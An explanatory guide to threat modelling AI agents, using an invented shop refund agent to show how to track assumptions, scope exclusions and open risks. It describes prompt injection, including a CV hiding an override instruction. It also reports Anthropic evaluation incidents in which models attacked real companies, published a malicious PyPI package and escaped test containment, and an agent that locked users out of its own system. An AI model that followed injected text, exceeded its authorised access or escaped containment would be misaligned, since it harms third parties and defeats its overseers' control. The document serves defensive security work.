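# Finding and tracking open risks in the threat model of an AI system

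## What a threat model records and what it leaves open

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system and what its builders will do about it. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software, and teams that build AI systems have adopted it. The resulting threat model records these risks and responses, along with what the system consists of. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Analysts therefore work from a description of the system, written by someone who had only partial knowledge of it.

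Every threat model depends on some matters that nobody has yet confirmed, decided, built or assigned. These are open risks. For example, a team may assume that a supplier deletes its data, or count on a spending limit that no programmer has written. Open risks are easy to lose sight of because a planned limit reads the same as a working one in a document that looks finished.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who published a book on threat modelling in 2014, organised the work around four questions. According to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, most modern approaches follow them:

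- **What are we working on?** The team chooses what to examine and draws a diagram of it.
- **What can go wrong?** The team considers who could get in without permission, and what a permitted user could do that nobody intended.
- **What are we going to do about it?** For each threat, the team makes the attack harder, removes the feature, passes the responsibility to someone else, or accepts the threat.
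- **Did we do a good job?** The team compares the diagram with what the engineers built, goes over the threats again, and makes sure that a test exists for each problem.

The Manifesto ends by asking whether the team did a "good enough" job, which is more realistic than asking whether the work is complete, since nobody finishes a list of everything that could go wrong. Practitioners also know that some issues remain open. *Threat modeling in practice*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, says a typical threat model includes "a list of assumptions that can be checked or challenged in the future". Other open issues, such as a control that nobody has built or a component that nobody is responsible for, are not assumptions and do not belong on that list.

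### A shop's support agent

In an invented example, an online shop answers its customers' e-mail with an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies from five countries, lists the usual parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part gives an attacker another way into the system.

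The shop did not train its model. It rents one that a supplier hosts, and the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day. It reads customer e-mail, a help wiki and the order database, and it has five tools:

- search the help pages;
- read orders;
- issue refunds, which the shop intends to cap at $500;
- send e-mail;
- run database queries through a shared service account, meaning a login that more than one program uses.

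When a customer asks how to return a coat, the agent searches the wiki and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, the text the model answers from. This step, called retrieval, lets the model use the shop's current rules, but it also lets anyone who can edit the wiki put text into the prompt.

The six agencies would probably advise the shop to reconsider. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying out money is hard to describe that way.

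The shop's team would normally answer "What are we working on?" by drawing a data-flow diagram. The basic version shows external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Here the customers and the model supplier are external entities, the agent program is a process, and the inbox, the wiki and the order database are data stores. Arrows show the data flows from the inbox to the agent, from the agent to the supplier and back, and between the agent and each tool.

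The team then draws trust boundaries on this diagram, often as dashed red lines. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the team trusts to different degrees. One runs between the customer's e-mail and the agent, and another between the shop and the supplier.

Whether there is a boundary between the wiki and the agent may depend on which definition a team uses. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, places a boundary between domains that different authorities control. The shop controls both its wiki and its agent, so a team using that definition might draw no boundary between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* places boundaries wherever levels of trust differ, even between two processes on one machine. If many employees can edit the wiki and few people review the edits, Microsoft's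 wider definition is safer because it puts the wiki on the list of things to check.

A correct diagram can also mislead. The arrow labelled "database queries" shows that the agent reaches the database, but not what the shared account allows it to do there.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example from recruiting in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). An employer's system instructs a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never interacts with the system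 directly. A customer could try the same attack on the shop by hiding a line in a complaint about a late parcel.

The title's comparison is with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything entered in the form as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint. Developers can lower the success rate of attacks by labelling the untrusted text, training models to prioritise the developers' instructions, or scanning for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures will probably never fix the flaw as parameterised queries did, and advises teams to plan as if an attacker had direct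 access to every tool the model can call.

For the shop, that means planning for a stranger who can issue refunds, send e-mail in the shop's name and query the database.

### Threat, vulnerability, residual risk, open risk

People in the field use "threat" loosely, sometimes to mean the attacker. W3C defines a threat as an event or action that could do harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to bring the event about. At the shop, a threat would be that a customer's e-mail makes the agent refund an order the customer never returned. If the refund tool accepted any order number without checking whose order it was, that would be a vulnerability.

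Residual risk is the risk that remains after the team counts the controls in place. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm, or helps recovery from it. The glossary entry *residual risk* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives several definitions, and all of them count measures that people have applied or performed. Planned measures do not reduce residual risk. Suppose the shop's refund service rejects every refund above $500. There is still a residual risk that an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection will take up to $500 at a time. The shop knows the most it can lose per refund and can decide whether to accept the risk.

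Now suppose nobody has confirmed where the cap is. It could be a rule in the refund service's code or a sentence in the agent's instructions asking it not to refund more than $500. A rule in the code holds whatever the model produces, but if the cap is only an instruction, the model may follow the hidden line in an e-mail instead. The location of the cap is an open risk. Until someone checks it, the shop cannot state its residual risk, because the most it could lose per refund is either $500 or whatever the payment system allows.

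Open risks fall into four categories, depending on whether the missing item is a confirmed fact, a decision, a piece of work or a person. Seven kinds of open risk found in AI systems fit these categories as follows.

| What is lacking | Kind of open risk | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not confirmed | Unconfirmed assumption | The team believes that the refund service enforces the $500 cap |
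| Fact not confirmed | Unknown data source | Nobody can say who wrote some of the wiki pages the agent retrieves |
| Decision not made | Unreviewed scope decision | The team left the supplier's model out of the analysis, and nobody has reviewed that choice |
| Decision not made | Critical tool right | Nobody with authority has decided whether the agent should run database queries at all |
| Work not done | Missing control | Nothing limits how many refunds the agent issues in a day |
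| Work not done | Missing telemetry | Staff cannot trace a refund back to the e-mail that led to it |
| Duty not assigned | Unclear ownership | No named person may accept a loss from wrong refunds |

In the table, a critical right is a tool right whose misuse would cause serious or irreversible harm. Telemetry means the logs and measurements that show what a system did.

The sorting is useful because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. An engineer can find out where the cap is by reading code for an hour, but someone with the authority to say no has to decide whether the agent should query the database. Adding a missing limit requires programming and a test, and a manager has to name an owner where there is none.

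The sorts overlap somewhat. Critical tool rights could also go under facts, because a team often has to find out what an account allows before anyone can decide about it. An entry can also change sort. If the engineer finds the cap only in the agent's instructions, the entry changes from an unconfirmed assumption to a missing control.

### Why AI systems leave more open

Ordinary software also has unconfirmed assumptions and absent owners. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, gives three reasons why AI makes threat modelling harder, and all three increase the number of open items.

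One is that the same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. Confirming facts can therefore take many tests. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly promises a refund in one conversation out of 10,000. At 2,000 conversations a day, that happens about every five days. If conversations are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 test conversations, that chance is about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the team would need about 30,000 tests, equal to fifteen days of real traffic.

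This is the easy case, in which failures occur at random. An attacker makes it harder, because they choose the wording and can try again. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, so finding no failures in English e-mail gives the team little evidence about e-mail in Portuguese.

Another reason is that AI systems mix instructions and data, which makes prompt injection possible. Conventional programs handle untrusted input as data, but a model receives conversation and instructions in one stream, and its training inclines it to comply. Microsoft therefore treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary and warns that trust assumptions "quietly accumulate" there. At the shop, this code joins the standing instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved wiki passages and the order records. Each was probably added for a sensible reason, but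 the team may never have asked how far to trust the combination, and the design documents may well not show whether it did. This is why Microsoft wants teams to model the system as it actually operates.

The remaining reason is that tools and memory extend the system's reach. An agent can call other services, save information and start further work on its own, so a small failure can spread. The six agencies describe a scenario similar to the shop's. A support agent looks up customer accounts, and the organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies present this as an illustration, not a real incident, but it shows how one unreviewed addition can create several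 open risks: an unconfirmed assumption about the component, an access right nobody decided on, and a missing permission check at each request.

Traditional threat modelling already allows for partial mitigations and accepted risks. Microsoft tells designers in its general guidance that security is not "all or nothing" and that partial mitigations are worth having, and accepting a threat has long been among the answers to Shostack's third question. Microsoft therefore overstates the contrast with AI in one place, where it describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that engineers can mitigate risks completely. AI changes how often a team ends up with a partial answer.

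Microsoft also says that residual risk is expected in AI systems because they are non-deterministic. This seems right about prompt injection, but a team could easily apply it too broadly. If the refund cap turns out to exist only in the agent's instructions, non-determinism doesn't justify leaving it there, because a few lines of ordinary code would enforce it.

Microsoft's account offers practitioners' judgement without measurements. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how current methods perform. It applies three AI-aware threat-modelling methods, all from 2024, to a real company's system, which reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments with the help of language models and writes market reports. It then compares the threats each method produced with OWASP's list of ten main risks for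 language-model applications, nine of which applied to this system.

All three methods identified leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data and excessive consumption of computing resources, and two identified prompt injection. None identified the other five of the nine risks: weaknesses in the supply chain, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe), unsafe handling of model outputs, leaks of the system's instructions and misinformation.

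These results come from one system, and the researchers matched threats to categories themselves, leaving out unclear matches, so they may have undercounted. Still, the gaps are in the areas where the shop is most exposed, which are the model it rents from a supplier and the tools that act on the world. Seven members of the company's development team reviewed the results. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, and for everyday use they wanted checklists, a connection to their ticketing system and clear ownership.

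The study did not test MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, 2026), a newer method designed for agents. It is an open playbook derived from an OWASP guide of April 2025 and a framework by the Cloud Security Alliance, though OWASP did not publish it. MAESTRO's *Overview* treats the method as overkill for a bare call to a model without tools or memory, but the shop's agent does much more than that. A team following the ten phases establishes the business context (1), maps the architecture (2), studies possible attackers (3), trust boundaries (4) and the movement of valuable data (5), identifies threats (6), plans controls (7), checks the source code for those controls (8), assesses the residual risk (9) and documents the result (10). The team finds open risks along the way. It writes down assumptions in phases 1 and 2, trust that nobody verifies in phase 4,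 gaps in the trail of data in phase 5 and missing controls in phase 7, and it names risk owners in phase 9. However, these findings are kept in separate documents, and the register prescribed for phase 9 identifies its entries by threat, so it has no obvious place for an assumption that nobody has yet connected to a threat.

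## Writing assumptions down and checking them

An assumption is a statement about the system or its surroundings that the threat model relies on and that could be false. Most assumptions are connected to a threat, even when nobody has written the connection down, because analysts usually make them to rule out a threat. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system and found that about 59% served to exclude a threat.

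### What analysts assume

In the STRIDE method, an analyst goes through a data-flow diagram and considers six kinds of threat to each part: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The study's system was a realistic commercial service that generates and delivers invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the threat models and security experts wrote five. All participants worked on paper for two and a half hours, covered only the delivery of documents, and left out denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each handed in a list of threats and a separate sheet of assumptions. Two researchers separately classified the assumptions, then settled their differences.

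A typical assumption that excluded threats was "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. Most of the assumptions that didn't exclude threats were reasons why a threat was present or how urgent it was. About 40% of all the assumptions were that some security measure was in place, as when the shop's team assumes that the refund service enforces the $500 cap.

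Participants stated the role of only about 30% of their assumptions. For example, someone would write that passwords are encrypted without mentioning which threats this ruled out. The researchers could nearly always work out the role from the rest of the threat model, but this took expert effort, and in a few cases they failed. They never discovered why one participant had noted that two components communicate through sockets, a common way for programs to exchange data.

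The researchers judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions (6.5%) implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had made at least one. One student assumed that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal whether a recipient has read a document. One of the experts' 38 assumptions was implausible. These figures probably understate how often assumptions are false, because the researchers flagged only clear cases, and a plausible assumption about key storage can still be false at a particular company.

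It is unclear how far the 59% applies to other teams. Nearly all the participants were students, 85% of them found assumptions difficult to write, and a time limit gives people a reason to exclude threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen reply that industry has deadlines too. The five experts excluded threats even more often, in 28 of their 38 assumptions, but they are too few for a comparison.

If an assumption is false, every threat it excluded is open again. A team that learns its keys are in a shared folder has to reconsider all the threats that need a stolen key, but it can't find them if it recorded only that the keys were stored safely. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore recommend recording both the assumption and the threats it excludes, so that an analyst can later look up why a threat is missing.

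### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote

A sheet of assumptions holds only those that somebody noticed. Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw (2018), in *Assumption-Driven Design*, describe a way to find more, based on decades of reviewing designs at the US National Security Agency. They offer no measurements and say the benefits are hard to quantify. The method is still useful because it gives a team specific questions to put to each component. For the shop's refund tool, meaning the function the agent calls and the refund service behind it, the questions could go like this:

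- What must be true of the tool for it to do its own job? It must pay the right amount in the right currency, and pay once even if the agent repeats a request after a timeout. The team then asks the same about the tool's parts, such as the code that compares an amount with the cap.
- What must be true of the tool for others to depend on it safely? The agent's designers count on it to refuse amounts above $500. The finance staff count on it to record every refund and to send money only to the card that paid.
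- What must be true of whatever the tool depends on? It reads prices from the order database, so nobody must have altered the order. If it also relies on the agent to identify the customer, then the sender's address on the e-mail must be genuine, and senders can forge addresses.

If the shared account that the agent uses to query the database can change orders as well as read them, someone who controls the agent could raise the price of an order and then request a refund. This risk is easy to miss when looking at refunds alone.

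Loscocco and colleagues also advise designers to imagine that an adversary has total control of one component at a time. At first, designers ignore how likely this is, because the aim is to find every assumption the design relies on. They later use the threat model to decide which of these assumptions need attention.

The first component to consider in an agent is the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats the model as completely untrusted and compares it to a computer user who may fall for a phishing e-mail. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, and on this view an agent's protections should hold even when an attacker controls the model. At the shop, such an attacker could choose any order number and any refund amount. A cap in the refund service would still stop a $600 refund, but the attacker could request $500 repeatedly or get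 a $1,200 order refunded in three parts. The team now has to decide whether it meant the cap to apply per request, per order, or per customer.

Each assumption then gets a confidence level (low, medium or high) and a threshold that level has to reach. The design is finished when every assumption meets its threshold. Loscocco and colleagues leave the meaning of the levels to the designer's judgement, so two engineers could easily rate the same assumption differently. The shop can reduce this disagreement by basing the levels on evidence. Confidence is low if the team has only a document or someone's word, medium if an engineer has inspected the code or settings, and high if someone has also tested the running system. The threshold depends on how much damage a false assumption would do.

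| Assumption | Evidence so far | Confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund service itself rejects any refund above $500 | Design document | Low | High |
| The shared account cannot change orders | None | Low | High |
| The payment provider pays a repeated request only once | Provider's documentation | Low | Medium |
| Every refund appears in the finance staff's daily report | An engineer read the code | Medium | Medium |

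All but the assumption about the daily report fall short of their thresholds, so they are open risks.

When an assumption lacks enough support, the team can gather more evidence or change the design. Loscocco and colleagues describe changing the design as trust relocation. A new security mechanism moves trust without removing it, so the designer should move it to the place that most deserves it. In their example, one central access control replaces the separate protections in many programs, so designers have only one mechanism to get right.

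If the shop moves its refund cap from the agent's instructions into the refund service, it no longer has to trust the model to respect the limit. Instead, it has to trust the code and whoever can change the setting, and assume that nothing can bypass the service. The agent could bypass it if, for example, the payment provider's password were stored in a database table the agent can read. The move is still worthwhile because an engineer can read and test a few lines of code, which nobody can do with a language model.

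A design change can also make an old assumption false. Loscocco and colleagues give the example of a company that adds wireless access to a wired office network. When the network was only wired, the company could reasonably assume that only its own computers could see the traffic. Radio signals reach the street, so the company now needs encryption, which requires new assumptions about keys. Loscocco and colleagues therefore review the whole list of assumptions after every change, including those they had already accepted.

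### Filling in an entry

MAESTRO, the playbook for threat modelling of agents, includes a form for assumptions in its *Templates*. The shop could fill in the form's six fields as follows.

| Field | What belongs there | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption ID | A running number | A1 |
| Description | A clear statement that could prove false | The refund service itself rejects any refund above $500 |
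| Rationale | Why the team believes it | The design document describes a cap; nobody has read the code |
| Impact if wrong | Threats that become relevant, ratings that change | T4, T7 and T9 return; the largest possible loss per refund is unknown |
| Validation method | How to find out | Read the code, then send the service requests for $500.00 and $500.01 |
| Status | Validated, unvalidated or invalidated | Unvalidated |

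The template gives "The system is mostly secure" as an example of a bad description. Few teams would write that, but the shop's first attempt, "Refunds are capped at $500", is also vague, though less so. If an engineer found the cap only in the agent's instructions, the shop could still claim the description was true, because an instruction is a kind of cap. The improved version names the component that must enforce the cap, and a single $501 refund paid by the service would prove it false.

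A broad assumption often has to be split before anyone can test it. *What do you assume?* (Corallo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) defines a security-related assumption as a statement that people take for true, that can be violated, and that someone makes from a certain perspective. The definition is based on interviews with nine security researchers at a German university and a review of 53 publications. An assumption can also have narrower sub-assumptions. For example, "The refund tool is safe" breaks down into statements about the cap, the receiving card and repeated requests, and each needs a different test. It makes sense to stop splitting when a single test can show whether a statement is true.

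MAESTRO treats the impact field as the most important because it determines what the team re-examines first. The shop's entry for A1 lists three threats. In T4, a hidden line in an e-mail makes the agent issue a large refund. In T7, the model accidentally misplaces a decimal point and refunds $4,900 for a $49 scarf. In T9, a thief steals the agent's credentials and sends large requests directly. Each of these threat records should also mention A1, so that anyone reading the record can see why the threat was set aside. A1 doesn't exclude the threat of many small refunds, because a hundred refunds of $500 come to $50,000 without any of them exceeding the cap.

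The form has no field for a date or a person, so an assumption marked "validated" could be one that somebody checked by looking at the code two years ago, and nobody would know whom to ask. Van Landuyt and Joosen mention an older template by Adam Shostack with fields for whom to talk to and who is following up. The shop should add both fields, along with the date of the last check and the kind of evidence it produced.

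*Templates* advises teams to start recording assumptions in the first phase of the work and to flag any high-impact, unvalidated assumption as a risk in its own right. An assumption can then enter the risk register before anyone has tied it to a threat.

If the check fails, the shop marks A1 as invalidated, reopens T4, T7 and T9, and records a missing control. Corallo and colleagues describe a similar change, in which an assumption becomes a requirement once someone is expected to make it true through a design decision.

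### Choosing a check

A team can check most assumptions by reading documents, inspecting the code and settings, or testing the running system.

Documents show what somebody intended or promised. They are quick to read, and for some assumptions they are the only evidence available. The shop can't look inside its model supplier's systems to see whether customers' messages are deleted after 30 days. A contract gives the shop a legal claim if the supplier breaks its promise, but the supplier may still have the messages. If that isn't good enough, the shop can remove names and addresses before it sends anything, so that it relies on its own removal step instead of the supplier's promise to protect those details.

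Inspection shows what the builders told the system to do. It can reveal cases that no tester would think to try, such as an exemption from the cap for refunds marked "approved by manager". It fails when the engineer reads the wrong thing. The code in the company's archive may be newer than the code running on the server, or a setting elsewhere may override the code the engineer read.

A live test shows what the system does, including the effects of settings the engineer overlooked. But it covers only the inputs someone tried, and careless testing of a payment system costs money.

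To check A1, the engineer should read the code and then send two requests, one for $500.00, which the service should accept, and one for $500.01, which it should reject. If the shop sells in euros, the engineer should repeat the test in euros. The engineer can start with a separate test copy of the service, but its settings may differ from the live ones, so the last test should be on the live service, with an order the shop placed and paid for itself. That way, if the cap is missing, the money goes back to the shop.

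These requests must go straight to the refund service. If the engineer instead poses as a customer and asks the agent for a $600 refund, and the agent declines, the model may just have followed its instructions that day. The team would learn nothing new about the service.

A few tests can settle a lot here because ordinary code, unlike the model, normally treats the same input the same way each time.

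Assumptions that something is absent need more care. Finding a second route to the payment provider disproves the assumption that there is only one, but a tester who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. It is usually best to list every credential and network connection from the settings and then try each one.

### A false assumption in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to deal with a false assumption of this kind in 2026. Before releasing its models, the company tests how well they can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which models doing such exercises broke into real systems. An outside partner had built all the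 test environments. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

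The failed assumption was that nothing in the test environment could reach the internet. It ruled out an obvious threat, that a model told to break into computers might break into someone else's. It also justified running the models without their usual safeguards, which Anthropic switches off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that testing this way is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

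Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, the security company Irregular, and says that neither side knew about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, Irregular's tests also involved models from OpenAI. Corallo and colleagues' point about perspective applies here because each organisation had only a partial view of the environment, and the assumption was then stated as a fact in the model's prompt.

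Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests began would have caught the problem, as would real-time monitoring. In the exercise with the shared company name, the model's environment had direct internet access, so an engineer could probably have caught the problem just by trying to connect from inside it to any outside server.

The PyPI case is harder because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise. An engineer who tested only the machine where the model started might have seen no connection and marked the assumption as validated. To find the connection, the engineer would have had to check what each machine and credential in the environment gave access to. A better entry would be "No machine in this environment, and no credential stored in it, gives access to the internet."

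Anthropic has since adopted a similar procedure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation. Partners are to analyse the settings first, then instruct the model under test to try to escape while people watch closely. Ideally, this test takes place inside a second sealed environment.

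Containment can still fail after an assumption has been validated. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A review of that environment's settings might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore also added monitoring that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

The first report also relied on the assumption that a model's written reasoning is strong evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet simulated. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

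It reached this view partly by replaying the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with edited evidence. In replays that began just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

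Anthropic also inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The replays used invented responses from the outside systems and started with the model already deep in an attack, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a shop's support agent would behave. Still, the drop suggests that a short test conversation may not be enough to check a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions, because the model might follow the cap there and ignore it later in a long conversation.

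Anthropic now asks partners to phrase boundaries in their instructions as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the shop wrongly tells the model in its prompt that refunds above $500 are impossible, the model has a reason to treat a large refund as harmless. The instruction "Do not issue refunds above $500" remains correct wherever the cap is.

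### Which assumptions to record

One objection to writing assumptions down is that there is no end to them. The shop also assumes that its processors add correctly and that its staff can read English. Loscocco and colleagues concede that tracking every assumption is burdensome without software, and they advise concentrating on those most relevant to security. They also doubt that anyone can be sure of having found them all. For example, researchers have used sound to make a device's motion sensor report movements that never happened, and few designers would have listed quiet surroundings as an assumption.

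A workable rule is to record an assumption if it meets both of these conditions:

- If it were false, a threat would return, a risk rating would rise or a control would stop working.
- Someone on the team could check it, or would do something differently on learning that it was false.

The refund cap easily qualifies, but the note about sockets in the student's threat model doesn't unless its author can point to a threat that depends on it. The supplier's promise to delete messages qualifies even though the shop can't test it, because the shop could send less data. The assumption that processors do arithmetic correctly meets the first condition but not the second. For assumptions like this, one general line about relying on the hosting company's hardware is enough, and the team reviews that line along with its other deliberate exclusions.

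The resulting list should be manageable. Participants in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study wrote about seven assumptions each on average. They covered part of one system and recorded only what occurred to them, so a real team using Loscocco and colleagues' questions should expect more. The team can start with the assumptions that rule out the most serious threats, and postpone a check if the risk is rated too low to justify the effort.

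### Checklist for assumptions

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does every threat the team crossed out have a written reason? | The assumption behind the exclusion, with the status "unvalidated" |
| Could a single observation prove each assumption false? | A narrower version that specifies the component and what it must do |
| Does each assumption list the threats that return if it is false? | The missing links; until someone adds them, treat the impact as high |
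| Has the team considered what an attacker could do with full control of each component? | The name of each component still to examine |
| Does the evidence for each high-impact assumption meet its threshold? | An open risk, with the check to carry out, the person responsible and a date |
| Did the last check take place after the last change to the component? | The status "unvalidated" again, with the date of the change |

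## Reviewing what was left out of scope

Every threat model leaves things out, because no team can analyse everything its system touches. A scope decision is a choice to leave out a component, an attacker or a kind of harm, such as "We did not examine the supplier". It differs from an assumption, which is a belief that could be false, such as "The supplier deletes messages after 30 days". No test can refute the decision not to examine the supplier, because it makes no claim about the supplier. It can still be a bad choice, and someone with authority has to agree to it.

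People often write a decision to leave something out of scope as if it were a belief. The shop's threat model contains the line "The model supplier is trusted", which sounds like a finding, but nobody at the shop investigated the supplier. If the team files that line as an assumption, an engineer has to validate it, has no way to do so, and leaves it marked "unvalidated" indefinitely, and nobody asks whether leaving the supplier out was sensible.

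Published threat models use similar wording. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that takes requests through chat messages and can run commands on its user's computer. The paper assumes that several components are trustworthy, including the operating system, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It "consequently" places attacks on the weights out of scope. That is fair for researchers studying malicious web pages and plugins. But a company that copies the sentence into its own threat model excludes these attacks without anyone there having decided to.

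A reviewer can tell the two apart by asking what the team did to find out. If the team did nothing and left the question to someone else, the line is a scope decision, however it is phrased.

### What to record for each exclusion

- **What the team leaves out.** "The supplier" is too broad, because it takes in the model's training, the storage of customers' messages and the answers the shop receives.
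- **Why.** The team may lack access or time, or expect little harm. "Out of scope" is not a reason.
- **Who agreed.** This should be a named person who can accept the consequences. An analyst who ran out of time can propose an exclusion but shouldn't approve it.
- **Who covers it instead.** The person or organisation named here has to confirm it. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer, but then the shop is accepting the risk and the record should say so.
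- **When it lapses.** Give a date, and any change that would end the exclusion sooner.

The fourth field is probably where a review finds the most trouble, because the other party may never have heard of the arrangement.

### Exclusions to look for

Some exclusions never reach the page at all, so a reviewer needs to know what teams commonly leave out.

The first exclusions to review are the model and its supplier. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the supplier of a hosted model can change it at will, and could even make it treat particular customers differently. Even an honest supplier may have to hand over data. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. Customers who run a model on their own machines avoid much of the data risk and can test a fixed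 copy, but no one can rule out hidden malicious behaviour by reading the weights.

Insiders are another frequent omission. Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes "compromises involving an insider" and social engineering (tricking staff). That makes sense for a bounty, since companies don't want strangers trying to trick their employees. In a threat model, the same exclusion also removes outsiders who steal an employee's password, because they can do whatever that employee can.

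Security analysts start from attackers, so they easily miss errors that happen without an attacker. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services, each step defensible on its own, until nobody could reach the system. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) allows for such cases by treating the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy even when nobody manipulates it. If the shop considered only attackers, it would leave out T7, the refund with a misplaced decimal point.

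Test environments often get less attention than live systems, although tests can do real damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into companies' systems during tests, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Those models had internet access by mistake. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic reported in August. A test can therefore belong in the threat model even when it is configured correctly. The shop should ask whether its test copy of the agent holds real customer e-mails or a working payment password.

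Finally, teams tend to stop at the model's output and ignore the systems that read it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes one resulting attack, called format corruption. If a model writes a file that uses commas to separate columns, an attacker who gets it to insert an extra comma can corrupt the data that other programs read from the file. Suppose the shop's agent writes a reason for each refund, and the finance staff's daily report stores reasons and amounts in such a file. An extra comma in a reason could push $480 into the wrong column. The refund would still appear in the report, as the team assumed, but the total would be wrong.

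### Gaps between combined threat models

Agentao is a software layer between a model and its tools. For each tool call the model proposes, Agentao allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Jin and colleagues trust the host application (the program Agentao is built into) and Agentao's enforcement mechanism, but not the model's plans, tool outputs or outside content.

Suppose the shop rebuilt its agent on Agentao and took its list of threats from Deng and colleagues. Setting the two threat models side by side gives this:

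| Threat | Deng and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in outside content | In scope | In scope |
| Malicious plugins | In scope | In scope |
| Agent errors without an attacker | In scope | In scope |
| An outside service misbehaves after an authorised request | Partly in scope, through manipulated responses | Out of scope |
| An attacker controls the host's operating system | Out of scope | Out of scope |
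| An attacker poisoned the model during training | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Nobody covers the last two rows, so the shop is responsible for them. Agentao would limit the harm from a poisoned model, because it checks tool calls regardless of why the model made them. The model could still give customers false information or issue refunds that the rules permit.

The table doesn't catch every gap. Agentao relies on the host application to set suitable rules. In Jin and colleagues' decision procedure, outside read-only mode, a valid call goes through if no rule matches it and nobody has marked its tool as needing confirmation. If the shop's programmers add the refund tool without a rule or a mark because they think Agentao guards payments, refunds will go through unchecked. Both threat models would be accurate, but each side would be relying on the other. To find gaps like this, the team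 has to review what each component relies on, as well as what its threat model excludes, and ask who ensures that this reliance is justified.

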